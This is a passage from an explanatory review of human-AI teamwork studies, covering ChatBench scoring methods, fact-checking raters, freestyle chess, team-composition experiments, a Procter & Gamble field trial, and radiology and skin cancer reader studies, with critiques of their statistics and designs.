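Chang and colleagues computed AI-alone scores in several ways, asking each model every question 50 times. In the letter-only method, the model had to reply with just A, B, C or D. A "few-shot" version of this method first showed the model five example questions. In the free-text method, the model received the question and the options without further instructions, and a second program call then extracted the chosen letter from its reply.

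A model that must answer with one letter can't write out its working, which matters a great deal in mathematics. On a public leaderboard that uses letter-only answers, GPT-4o scored 84 percent across MMLU but 48 percent on high school mathematics and 51 percent on college mathematics. In ChatBench, 228 of the 396 questions are mathematical. When people used the chatbot, however, it could reply at length.

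Riedl and Weidmann give solo scores of 71 percent for GPT-4o and 39 percent for Llama-3.1-8b. These are probably letter-only scores, because the gap between them is 32 points, while Chang and colleagues report a 25-point gap for free text. Several of Riedl and Weidmann's further analyses also use the few-shot scores, which are letter-only. If the 71 percent is also letter-only, they are comparing people whose AI could show its working with an AI that couldn't.

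Kong and colleagues' 88.4 percent isn't a pure AI-alone score either, because it measures how often GPT-4o recommended the right letter in participants' own conversations, which depends on what they typed. They also excluded 685 of 2,884 conversations, nearly a quarter, because the AI never recommended a definite letter. Across both AIs, the recommended letter was right in 83.8 percent of the remaining conversations. Counting the excluded conversations as failures would lower that to 63.9 percent.

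The choice of method changes the gap between the two AIs far more than it changes the gap between the two kinds of team.

| Analysis | How it scores the AI alone | Gap between the AIs alone | Gap between the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedl and Weidmann | Probably letter-only | 32 points | About 6 points |
| Chang and colleagues | Free text | 25 points | 5 or 9 points, depending on whether people answered first |
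| Kong and colleagues | Letter recommended in users' conversations, if any | 10 points | 6 points |

Free text is the fairest of these baselines for someone deciding whether to involve a person at all, because it comes closest to what they would get by pasting in the whole question and copying the answer. Against this baseline, GPT-4o did significantly better alone than with a human on the mathematics questions. Across all subjects, the team scored below GPT-4o on 57 percent of questions and above it on 15 percent. The split was nearly even for Llama-3.1-8b, with the team below on 39 percent and above on 44 percent. Kong and colleagues' conclusion about GPT-4o is therefore better supported, even though their AI-alone score is unusual.

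To find out why people lowered GPT-4o's score, Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o had answered the question correctly in all 50 free-text attempts. In 36 percent of them, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the user didn't adopt it. It gave no clear answer in 43 percent and a wrong one in 21 percent. In most of these conversations, the user's first real message wasn't a close copy of the question, and it often left out something important. Poor prompting therefore lowered the score more than distrust did. Kong and colleagues miss much of this effect because they leave out conversations without a recommendation.

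People's judgment about when to follow the AI could also improve results. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the person's answer and the AI's, using only the person's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer more often than people did and raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 percent. With Llama-3.1-8b, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the participants. Participants could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule did not use, and this may have helped them catch some of the weaker AI's errors.

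The scoring method also affects Riedl and Weidmann's argument that people do more than copy the AI. They find that people improved even on questions the AI "could not solve alone", enough to raise a 50 percent chance of success to 69 percent. But they count a question as unsolvable if the AI's few-shot accuracy on it was 50 percent or lower. GPT-4o might fail such a question when it can answer with only one letter but solve it easily in conversation, and the person could then have copied the answer.

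Another of their analyses avoids this problem by using free-text scores. On questions that the person and the AI would each probably get wrong alone, the team scored 4.6 points higher than it would have by always taking the answer of whichever was more accurate on that question. This is better evidence that some people and AIs did something together that neither would have done alone, but it applies only to these hard questions and doesn't show that the team beats GPT-4o overall.

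GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b date from 2024, and current models are far better at such questions, so these results don't show whether a person would add anything today. They do show that the same human answers can support opposite conclusions about synergy if researchers restrict the AI when testing it alone or drop the conversations in which it fails to answer.

### Advice without conversation

Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar analysis to an older experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which people couldn't talk to the AI. The experiment asked people to judge whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative, and to answer logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. It randomly assigned them to work alone or to see an AI's answer, its confidence and, in most cases, an explanation. The reanalysis covers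 1,621 people.

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| Team | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Effect of AI when it was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Effect of AI when it was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

The team achieved synergy on all three tasks, but only because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. On each of the 23 questions that the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people alone. People also differed in how readily they followed the AI, and on the beer reviews and LSAT questions this varied almost as much as their own judgment did. A person who defers a lot will look skilled when the AI is accurate and unskilled when it isn't, so a test of skill at using AI needs enough questions that the AI gets wrong.

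Bansal and colleagues' original analysis treated the questions as fixed, so it established synergy only on those questions, but researchers usually want to know about the whole type of task. The LSAT part had 20 questions, of which the AI got only seven wrong, and a different 20 might have given a different result. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool, the team's advantage over the better of human and AI remained on both kinds of review. On the LSAT the estimate was 4.2 points, but the 95 percent interval ran from a loss of 2.1 to a gain of 9.9. Synergy might still exist on that task, but 20 questions are too few to establish it, however many people answer them.

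Riedl and Weidmann contrast these losses with the gains in ChatBench and conclude that conversation lets people benefit even when the AI is wrong. But "wrong" means different things in the two experiments. In the older one, the AI showed every participant a wrong answer, whereas in ChatBench the AI had failed a separate test and may still have given the participant the right answer.

### Raters who became more accurate

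Users' skill can also change during a research programme. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind. Paid online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's AI, Gemini, were accurate. In the first wave, the raters worked without AI assistance and were right 75.1 percent of the time, while an AI fact-checker scored 87.7 percent on the same 1,918 sentences.

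The researchers then focused on 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence in its verdict. The AI was right on only 60.5 percent of these. In a second wave, separate groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's output, and one group saw none. Raters without assistance scored 69.3 percent. Those who saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations scored 73.3 percent, the only significant improvement. This evidence helped raters when the AI's verdict was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong.

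When the AI was right, raters who also saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence scored 84 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for raters without assistance. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than the unassisted raters, and they showed no significant gain overall.

By the third wave, raters without assistance scored 82.7 percent on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1. On the low-confidence sentences, the search results and quotations no longer gave a significant benefit. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now reduced the odds of a correct rating by about 27 percent.

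Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, since all three waves drew on the same pool of raters. That is plausible, but the same people may not have taken part in each wave. Poor raters may have dropped out, or the third wave may have attracted more capable members of the pool. Either would raise the average even if nobody had learned anything.

Selection would have to be strong to explain the whole rise. If raters' true accuracy followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, losing the entire less accurate half would raise the average by about 8 points, close to the observed 7.6. Learning combined with weaker selection could produce the same rise much more easily. The best check would compare the first-wave and third-wave scores of people who took part in both.

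Both explanations imply that third-wave raters were more accurate, and that the assistance was therefore less useful to more skilled people. But a significant benefit in one wave and a nonsignificant one in another don't prove that the benefit shrank. There is stronger evidence that the full output did harm, because the researchers compared raters who saw it with unassisted raters in the same wave.

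### Delegating to an agent

In these experiments, people answered short questions and the AI advised them. AI agents can carry out a series of steps by themselves, so people who use them must also decide how much of the work to hand over. Ma and colleagues (October 2026) studied 20 professionals who used the same agent on the same task. Those who delegated more finished more of the work, but they also produced invalid work more often. Heavy delegation would therefore look like skilled use of AI if judged by completion, but like over-reliance if judged by validity.

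A study of 20 people can show that users of the same agent get very different results on the same task, and observing them closely can reveal how things go wrong. But 20 people are too few to estimate precisely how strong the pattern is in general. A correlation of 0.5 among 20 people, for example, would have a 95 percent interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, which covers anything from almost no relationship to a strong one.

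Expertise could also be a confounder, since the heavy delegators may have known less about the task. Researchers could rule this out by randomly assigning some people to delegate freely and others to check each step before the agent continues.

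## Experiments that vary who is on the team

Each laboratory experiment above paired one person with one AI. Teams can also have several people, several AI systems or both. Researchers who change a team's members usually change several other things at the same time.

### Freestyle chess

The best-known story about team composition comes from a 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament on the website Playchess.com, which any combination of people and computers could enter as a team. About 50 teams began in the qualifier, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), and titled players such as grandmasters joined in the next stage. The winning team, ZackS, was two American amateurs with three ordinary computers.

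ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives the ratings of ZackS's two members as 1,685 and 1,398, and says their opponents included grandmasters rated 1,000 points higher. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1,000 points lower is expected to score about 0.3 percent. Yet ZackS won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also used computers and had a colleague rated above 2,600.

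In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov (2010) wrote that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and "strong human + machine + inferior process". People still repeat this lesson.

In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), the winners describe a careful process of picking about three candidate moves, analysing different lines separately, and then comparing the lines across chess programs. But they also differed from other teams in many other ways. They were two people, while some opponents played alone. They had three computers and several programs, and they knew how each program tended to misjudge positions, which is AI skill more than process. They had also prepared their openings thoroughly. Before the decisive game of the final, one of them had tested the opening in hundreds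 of games, and by the sixteenth move the team had more time on its clock than it started with.

Any of these factors could explain the tournament win. To isolate the effect of process, an organiser would have to randomly assign different procedures to the same players and computers and compare the results.

Chance may have helped too. ZackS won the final with one win and three draws. If two evenly matched teams draw half their games, each has a 36 percent chance of winning a four-game match outright. Luck is a poor explanation for the whole run, since ZackS also scored 6 out of 7 in the qualifier and 6.5 out of 8 in the main event. But Kasparov drew his lesson from one exceptional team, chosen because it won. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, so strong humans generally did well.

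Kasparov's earlier matches against Veselin Topalov give a cleaner comparison, though a tiny one. In 1998, Kasparov beat Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. A month later they played again, each with a computer, and drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the computer had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

How much the human contributed also depended on how strong the computers were. In 2005, the powerful Hydra machines failed to reach the quarter-finals. But ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 participants in the qualifying stage of the sixth event.

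### Most experiments use one person and one AI

Controlled experiments could answer questions that the chess tournament can't, but few vary the team. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams, of which 34 used one person and one AI. Seven used two people with one AI, six used one person with two AIs, and six used more than three people with one AI. None had several people and several AIs on the same team.

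The AI and the people also tended to have different roles. An AI advised others in 32 studies and managed them in 2, while people managed in 20 and advised in 4. Games were the most common kind of task. Hughes and Habli sorted the studies by features such as who led the team and how much its members depended on each other, and found five main types. They question whether a finding about one type applies to another.

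Their count covers only papers that use the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it misses relevant work under other names, such as *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024). That study randomly assigned 122 teams of three to five people to work without AI, with one shared ChatGPT access point, or with one per member. Still, the emphasis on pairs matches the products people use. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) complains that AI is still a "single-player technology", built for one person who works with one AI or directs many agents.

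### What changes when an AI takes a person's place

Suppose researchers replace one member of a three-person team with an AI, and the team does better. That result alone doesn't show that people and AI work well together, because the swap changes at least four things.

The team's total skill changes if the AI is better or worse at the task than the person it replaced. Team size can change too, since adding an AI to a pair makes a team of three. Replacing a person with an AI keeps the team the same size but leaves fewer people to do the work.

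Adding an AI also changes how a team communicates. It may reduce the time people spend explaining themselves, or it may dominate the conversation. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes an experiment by Nixon and colleagues in which students discussed whether to send a rescue team after a stranded climber. In 16 of 33 groups, one of the three members was an AI. It talked more than anyone else and contributed the least new information, while the two students responded less to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging. Some of the drop in responsiveness could be because each student had one human partner instead of two. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) also found that the AI communicated more than its human teammates, and that all-human teams talked more than mixed ones as the task got harder.

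Finally, the swap changes who is responsible. A person who shares a task with two colleagues may leave the checking to them. If an AI replaces one of those colleagues, the person may check more, knowing that nobody else will, or less, assuming that the AI is doing it. Researchers can't tell which happened if they record only the final score.

### The nominal team

Researchers can separate the effect of teamwork from most of these changes by comparing the real team with a nominal team. The nominal team's members work apart, and a rule chosen in advance combines their answers. The rule might take a majority vote or the most confident answer, as the DeepMind fact-checking study did when it combined human and AI ratings by confidence. Both teams have the same members, and therefore the same skill, size and AI. If they also get the same amount of time, any difference between their scores comes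 from working together.

A simple calculation shows how much a team can gain without any teamwork. Suppose each person gets 70 percent of yes-or-no questions right and each AI gets 80 percent, as in the earlier worked example. Three members answer separately, and the team takes the majority answer. The people's mistakes are independent of each other's and of the AIs', but the AIs may or may not make the same mistakes as each other.

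| Team | If the AIs err independently | If the AIs make identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Two people, one AI | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| One person, two AIs | 86.4% | 80.0% |
| Three AIs | 89.6% | 80.0% |

If three people each answer 70 percent of questions correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote of their separate answers is correct 78.4 percent of the time. If the same three people discussed every question and scored 76 percent, a study that compared them with individuals would report a six-point benefit from teamwork, even though discussion had lowered their score by 2.4 points relative to the vote.

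Replacing one person with an AI raises the score to 82.6 percent, again with no collaboration. A second AI helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two copies of the same AI always outvote the person, so the team does no better than one AI alone.

The test for synergy is a special case of this comparison, in which the rule is "always use the better member's answer". With three or more members, a vote can be much harder to beat than this rule.

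The comparison requires a task that people can do separately, with their results combined afterwards. For tasks that can't be split this way, like playing a football match, researchers need a different control, such as replacing a team member with a new person instead of an AI.

### Replacing teammates with AI

*Who/What Is My Teammate?*, by Schelble and colleagues, compared four kinds of team in NeoCITIES, a simulation of managing emergency services. The teams were all human, two humans and an AI, one human and two AIs, or all AI. The all-AI teams performed best, followed by the mixed teams and then the all-human teams.

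This is evidence that adding AI produced augmentation but not synergy, since the teams with no humans did best. The ranking also roughly matches the middle column of the table above, where nobody collaborates. Emergency management isn't a majority vote, but if an AI is better at the task than a person, each replacement of a person with an AI should raise the score even if teamwork contributes nothing. To show an effect of teamwork, researchers would need to find that mixed teams did better or worse than expected from their members' individual skills.

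Members' feelings about the team were a poor guide to its results. Mixed teams rated their shared understanding 58 percent lower than all-human teams did, yet they scored higher. In the later slides *Assessing Performance in Human-AI Teams*, Schelble (2025) recommends that the AI's own actions not dominate the measure of team performance, because a strong AI could hide poor coordination by earning most of the team's score itself. Schelble adds that results vary more as human-AI teams get larger, so researchers need more teams to detect the same effect.

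Replacing a teammate with a better player can also make a team worse. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) had pairs play a cooperative video game in which an automated player outperformed humans. According to Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board, Performance Drops* (2024), 110 pairs played 12 rounds, collecting ingredients for a recipe. After six rounds, the researchers replaced one member of some pairs with the automated player. Over the next six rounds, those pairs collected three fewer ingredients on average than the pairs that stayed together.

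Coordination failures went up, and the remaining humans trusted the team less and put in less effort. The AI's greater skill did not make up for the lost coordination and effort.

Part of that loss may come from breaking up an established pair, whoever the replacement is. The three-ingredient figure compares new partnerships with old ones, so it can't separate the effect of an AI partner from the effect of an unfamiliar one. But according to the abstract that the Innovation Growth Lab published, the researchers also randomly introduced new human players. Comparing teams that got an AI with teams that got a new human would show whether the AI itself contributed to the loss.

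The researchers tested players' skill beforehand and found that the damage was especially large in low- and medium-skilled teams. Among the Stall Catchers players, by contrast, an AI adviser helped the weakest people most. The AI's role could explain the difference. A weak player can copy an adviser's answer but has to coordinate with an AI teammate, and may be less able to adapt when that teammate plays in an unfamiliar way. If so, whether AI favours novices or experts depends partly on the AI's role on the team. The damage was also larger in the short term, so six rounds may overstate the long-run damage.

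### One person or two, with or without AI

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, varied team size and access to AI separately. The analysis covered 791 employees, each of whom spent a day in 2024 developing a product idea for their own business unit. Some worked alone and others worked in pairs of one commercial specialist and one research and development (R&D) specialist. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs had an AI tool built on GPT-4. Experts who didn't know which condition a proposal came from rated its quality from 1 to 10.

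The gains below are in standard deviations, relative to people who worked alone without AI.

| | Proposals | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | 0 |
| Two people, no AI | 115 | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Giving a teammate to someone who already had AI improved average quality by only 0.02.

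The researchers also suggest that about 60 percent of the AI's benefit to individuals came from replacing what a human teammate provides. AI added 0.37 for individuals but only about 0.15 for pairs, and they attribute the 0.22 difference to something pairs already had. They call this split indicative, but it is less certain than that. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95 percent interval of about −0.10 to 0.55 for the difference, so the data are compatible with AI helping pairs as much as individuals.

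No-shows also weakened the comparison between pairs and individuals. If one member of a planned pair didn't turn up, the researchers moved the other to the individual condition. Individuals ended up with nearly two more years at the company than pair members, and about 60 percent of them were R&D specialists, compared with 50 percent in the pairs. Adjusting for experience and other traits raised the estimated advantage of pairs without AI from 0.24 to 0.31. The comparisons between people with and without AI are more reliable because those groups were similar.

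When people worked alone without AI, R&D specialists proposed more technical ideas and commercial specialists proposed more market-focused ones. This difference largely disappeared when they had AI. That supports the claim that AI can supply some of what a colleague from another department would, at least at this early stage of product development.

The evidence on expertise is less clear. The researchers compared employees who regularly develop new products with employees who do so less often. AI raised the quality of individual work by 0.43 in the more experienced group and 0.32 in the less experienced one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More importantly, the two groups scored almost the same when they worked alone without AI. Job type was therefore a poor measure of domain expertise on this task, and comparing the groups gives little evidence about whether AI helps experts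 or novices more.

There was also no AI-alone condition, so we can't tell whether any of these teams achieved synergy. This matters because many participants kept more than 75 percent of the AI's text in their final proposals.

None of the four conditions was a nominal pair, but the published figures allow an estimate. If two people write separate proposals and the quality of proposals follows a bell curve, the better of the two will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Real pairs without AI scored 0.24 above it. A company could therefore do better by having two people work separately and choosing the better proposal, provided it can tell which is better. A judge whose ratings correlated at about 0.43 with the experts' would choose well enough to match the real pairs.

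The same reasoning applies to exceptional ideas. Pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top 10 percent about 15 percent of the time, compared with 5.8 percent for individuals without AI. The researchers take this as a sign of synergy between human collaboration and AI. The middle column below shows how often at least one of two people working separately would produce a proposal this good, if their results were independent.

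| | One person | Two people working apart | Real pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.8% | 11.3% | 9.5% |
| With AI | 7.7% | 14.8% | 15.0% |

Having two attempts instead of one is enough to explain nearly all of the pairs' advantage. These percentages are uncertain by several points, and two people who use the same AI might produce similar proposals, which would lower the middle figure. But the experiment provides little evidence that talking to each other helped pairs with AI find exceptional ideas.

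### Groups that discuss the AI's advice

Natali, Marconi and colleagues come closer to a direct test in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. They gave master's students 19 logic puzzles to work on with an AI, either individually or in groups of four. The AI was simulated, and its scripted answers were right for 13 puzzles and wrong for 6. Everyone first answered each puzzle privately and stated their confidence.

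Some groups then discussed the puzzle for a minute and gave a group answer before seeing the AI's advice. For these groups, the researchers also calculated the answer of a "nominal team" by combining the members' private responses, weighted by confidence. The error counts, which imply four such groups and 76 answers in total, show what each stage added.

| Stage | Errors out of 76 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
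| Private answers, combined by confidence | 38 | 50% |
| After discussion | 32 | 58% |
| After seeing the AI's advice | 19 | 75% |

Discussion removed six errors, and the stage with the AI removed thirteen. These numbers suggest that the AI helped more than discussion, although Natali and colleagues conclude that deliberation with peers is the most powerful aid to performance. Neither number isolates the effect of discussion or of the AI, because each stage also gave the group another minute to think, and the group could keep talking after it saw the AI's advice. A fairer test would give the nominal team the extra minute too.

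Other groups saw the AI's advice before any discussion and finished at 79 percent accuracy. But those groups were already more accurate on their private answers (58 percent compared with 50), and they had two minutes with the advice instead of one, so the result doesn't show that it's better to start with the AI.

Students who worked alone with the AI scored 69 percent, about the same as the AI's 68. The groups appear to have done better than the AI, but neither group result differs significantly from the AI's. Comparing the groups with the individuals also repeats the problem of team size, because four people could notice a mistake instead of one. The right comparison would combine the final answers of four students who each used the AI separately. But a vote might help them less than it would help four independent people, since all four saw the same wrong advice on the same six puzzles.

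In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues studied something close to a nominal team. A person and an AI separately decided how many resources to send to each city in a simulated pandemic, and the team adopted whichever choice was made with more confidence. In an experiment with 20 people, individuals made the best choice about 60 percent of the time, the AI about 65 percent, and the two combined about 80 percent.

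The AI had an unrealistic advantage in this apparent case of strong synergy without discussion. The researchers calculated its confidence partly from whether its choice was actually the best one, which a real AI wouldn't know. In a second experiment, they added an AI that imitated human decisions and whose confidence was a less reliable sign that it was right. Teams with that AI outperformed the person but not the AI. Combining answers by confidence works only to the extent that members are more confident when they are right.

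## Studies of clinicians and patients using AI

Before selling certain kinds of software that mark possible abnormalities on medical images, a company in the United States must show that clinicians perform better with it. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes this requirement and calls for enough test cases from subgroups defined by confounders and effect modifiers to estimate performance in each one. These are subgroups of cases, but the clinicians who read the cases also differ.

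### The multi-reader, multi-case study

The standard way to test such software is a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several clinicians (the readers) judge the same stored cases with and without AI. The study is fully crossed if every reader judges every case both ways, as the FDA's *iMRMC Software to do Multi-reader Multi-case Statistical Analysis of Reader Studies* explains. Each reader and each case then appears equally often with and without AI, so a strong reader or an easy case can't favour either condition.

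A reader who sees a case twice may remember it, so researchers usually leave a gap of several weeks, called a washout, between readings. They also vary whether the reading with AI comes first or second, because if it always comes second, practice or a second look could produce a gain that seems to come from the AI. *The virtual reference radiologist* describes a 2023 study in which radiologists always read without AI first, and the gap between readings averaged only six days. Their accuracy rose from 75.4 to 78.3 percent with AI, which was not a significant change, and the least experienced gained most.

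Many studies have similar problems. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies, only four of which were fully crossed. In nine, the same reader diagnosed each case first without AI and then with it.

The analysis has to treat both the readers and the cases as samples. A hospital wants to know how the AI will affect radiologists and X-rays in general, and the ones in the study only stand in for them. Gallas (2022), in *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*, an FDA tutorial, lists three sources of random variation: how difficult the cases are, how skilled the readers are, and how particular readers do on particular cases. In a simplified version of the tutorial's formula, the uncertainty in the AI's average effect is

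variance = σ_C² / N_C + σ_R² / N_R + σ_RC² / (N_C × N_R)

Here N_C and N_R are the numbers of cases and readers. The three σ's are standard deviations that measure how much the AI's effect varies between cases, between readers, and between individual readings for any other reason.

Suppose these are 30, 4 and 40 percentage points, and 10 readers each read 100 cases. The standard error of the average effect, which is the square root of the variance, is 3.5 points. With 100 readers, it falls only to 3.1, because they all read the same 100 cases. With 10 readers and 1,000 cases, it falls to 1.6. A researcher who treated the 10,000 pairs of readings from the 100 readers as independent would report a standard error of 0.5 points, about a sixth of the correct 3.1.

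### Radiologists who gained nothing on average

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran one of the largest experiments of this kind, with 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases. The AI was a 2019 image classifier that gave a probability for each finding without explaining it, so the results come from outdated technology. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI was not given.

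The researchers used three designs because each had weaknesses that the others could offset. In the first, 159 radiologists read 15 cases in each of the four conditions and never saw a case twice. Memory of a case couldn't affect the results, but the researchers couldn't compare the same radiologist's readings of a case across conditions. In the second, 33 radiologists read 60 cases, each in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then again with it, so the effect of AI can't be separated from the effect of a second look. The gap between readings in the second design seems to have kept memory from affecting the results, since radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it but not when they had only seen it in an earlier session.

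The researchers measured accuracy against the averaged judgment of five chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Showing the radiologists its predictions moved their answers about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but didn't make them significantly more accurate on average. Showing them the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent.

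The average combines gains and losses. AI assistance helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and hurt when the AI was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists update their beliefs:

log-odds of the stated probability = b × (AI's evidence) + d × (radiologist's own evidence)

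The best-fitting model had *b* smaller than *d*, meaning that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight (undertrust). They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came partly from the same X-ray, which is the correlation neglect described earlier. In Kong and colleagues' model, an AI that is more accurate than a person can't lower that person's overall accuracy, but it can still mislead them on some cases.

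Agarwal and colleagues compared performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the finding gets a higher rating than one without it. The AI alone scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's scored 0.88, which shows there was potential for synergy. Since radiologists didn't combine the two this well, the researchers calculate that most cases should go to either the AI or an unassisted radiologist, and few to a radiologist with AI.

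### Does experience predict who benefits?

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) used data from 140 radiologists to look for traits that predicted who gained from AI. They measured error as the gap between a radiologist's stated probability and the specialists', on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effect of AI on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase.

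None of three traits predicted the benefit: years of experience, specialising in chest radiology, or having used AI tools before. When the researchers combined all three to predict who would gain more, the group with the higher predicted gain improved by 0.07 points and the other group by 0.09. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the true difference could still be as large as about 0.4 points in the expected direction. Experience could therefore matter somewhat, but it was of little use for choosing who should get the AI.

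Radiologists who made larger errors without AI did not reliably gain more from its assistance. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, because using the same cases for both created a false correlation through regression to the mean.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analyzed all 227 radiologists and reached a somewhat different conclusion. Martin scored 15 findings per case as right or wrong and found that average accuracy rose from 90.1 to 90.6 percent with AI. Less accurate radiologists tended to gain more, but this link fell just short of statistical significance until the analysis also accounted for calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those one standard deviation less accurate than average gained about 0.7 points more. Among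 radiologists with similar accuracy, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 points more.

Two radiologists who are both right 85 percent of the time may respond differently to AI if one is 87 percent confident on average and the other 95 percent, because the more confident one has less reason to listen to it. This explanation is plausible, but Martin observed these traits rather than assigning them. The associations were also weaker and not significant in a subset of 140 radiologists intended to approximate Yu and colleagues' sample. The larger sample and the different measure of accuracy could both have contributed to the disagreement.

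Studies of skin cancer diagnosis usually find that less experienced clinicians benefit more from AI help. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler report an experiment in which 302 people, mostly dermatologists and dermatology residents, diagnosed images first alone and then with help from an AI system that is now outdated. Accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 percent when the AI showed a probability for each of seven diagnoses. The improvement probably did not come just from seeing the images twice, because participants also diagnosed alone first when the AI's output was presented in two other ways, and their accuracy did not improve.

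People with more experience gained less from the AI, but the correlation was only −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in benefit. The least experienced group changed 26 percent of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 15 percent for experts. Experts gained only when they had been unsure of their diagnosis.

The 77.0 percent scored with AI support is not clearly better than the AI's score alone, although the paper's abstract says that AI support beat both physicians and AI alone. The AI scored 80.3 percent in a separate test on the benchmark that supplied the images, or 77.7 percent when each diagnosis counted equally. Clearer evidence of synergy comes from combining the AI's probabilities with the answers of many people, which is a form of nominal team.

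Krakowski and colleagues pooled results from ten skin cancer studies, including this one. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that clinicians detect, and specificity is the share of harmless lesions they identify as harmless.

| Group | Studies | Sensitivity, alone → with AI | Specificity, alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 7 | 81.8% → 86.5% | 79.2% → 87.2% |
| Residents | 6 | 77.8% → 85.4% | 80.1% → 87.6% |
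| Other medical professionals | 4 | 66.3% → 79.3% | 70.1% → 80.9% |

The group that includes primary care doctors, nurse practitioners and medical students gained the most in both sensitivity and specificity. Their larger gain in specificity seems to reflect only that they had more mistakes to correct, since AI removed 36 percent of their false alarms, compared with 38 percent among both dermatologists and residents. The groups differed more in sensitivity, where AI removed 39 percent of this group's missed cancers and 26 percent of dermatologists'. But the groups come from partly different studies, with different images and AI systems.

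The radiology and skin cancer results conflict less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues compared qualified radiologists with more than six years of experience to those with less, while the skin cancer studies compared specialists to people with little training in the subject. Differences in how much AI helps are easier to find across that wider range of expertise. Even there, years of experience are a poor guide to an individual, and a direct test of skill would probably work better. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* describes a study that sorted 41 readers by their scores on introductory image tests.

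The AI's skill level also matters. According to HMP Global (2026), a study by Anriot and colleagues found that a recent skin cancer model performed about as well as physicians with 3 to 10 years of experience, but no better than experts. A beginner could gain a lot by copying the model's answers, but an expert would have to work out when they were right.

### Why the share of AI errors can decide the result

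Engineers at Ohio State University developed Joint Activity Testing, a method that measures how people perform when an AI does well, moderately and badly. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they describe their experiment, in which participants each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. Depending on the experimental condition, participants saw no AI output, a predicted risk of an emergency, AI annotations on the patient's data, or both the prediction and the annotations. They then rated their concern about the patient from 0 to 10.

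Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 percent better with the AI's most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 percent worse with its most misleading ones. A loss of 100 percent would mean that they were equally concerned about emergencies and other patients, and a larger loss that they were less concerned about emergencies. Adding the annotations to the predictions made little difference, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction.

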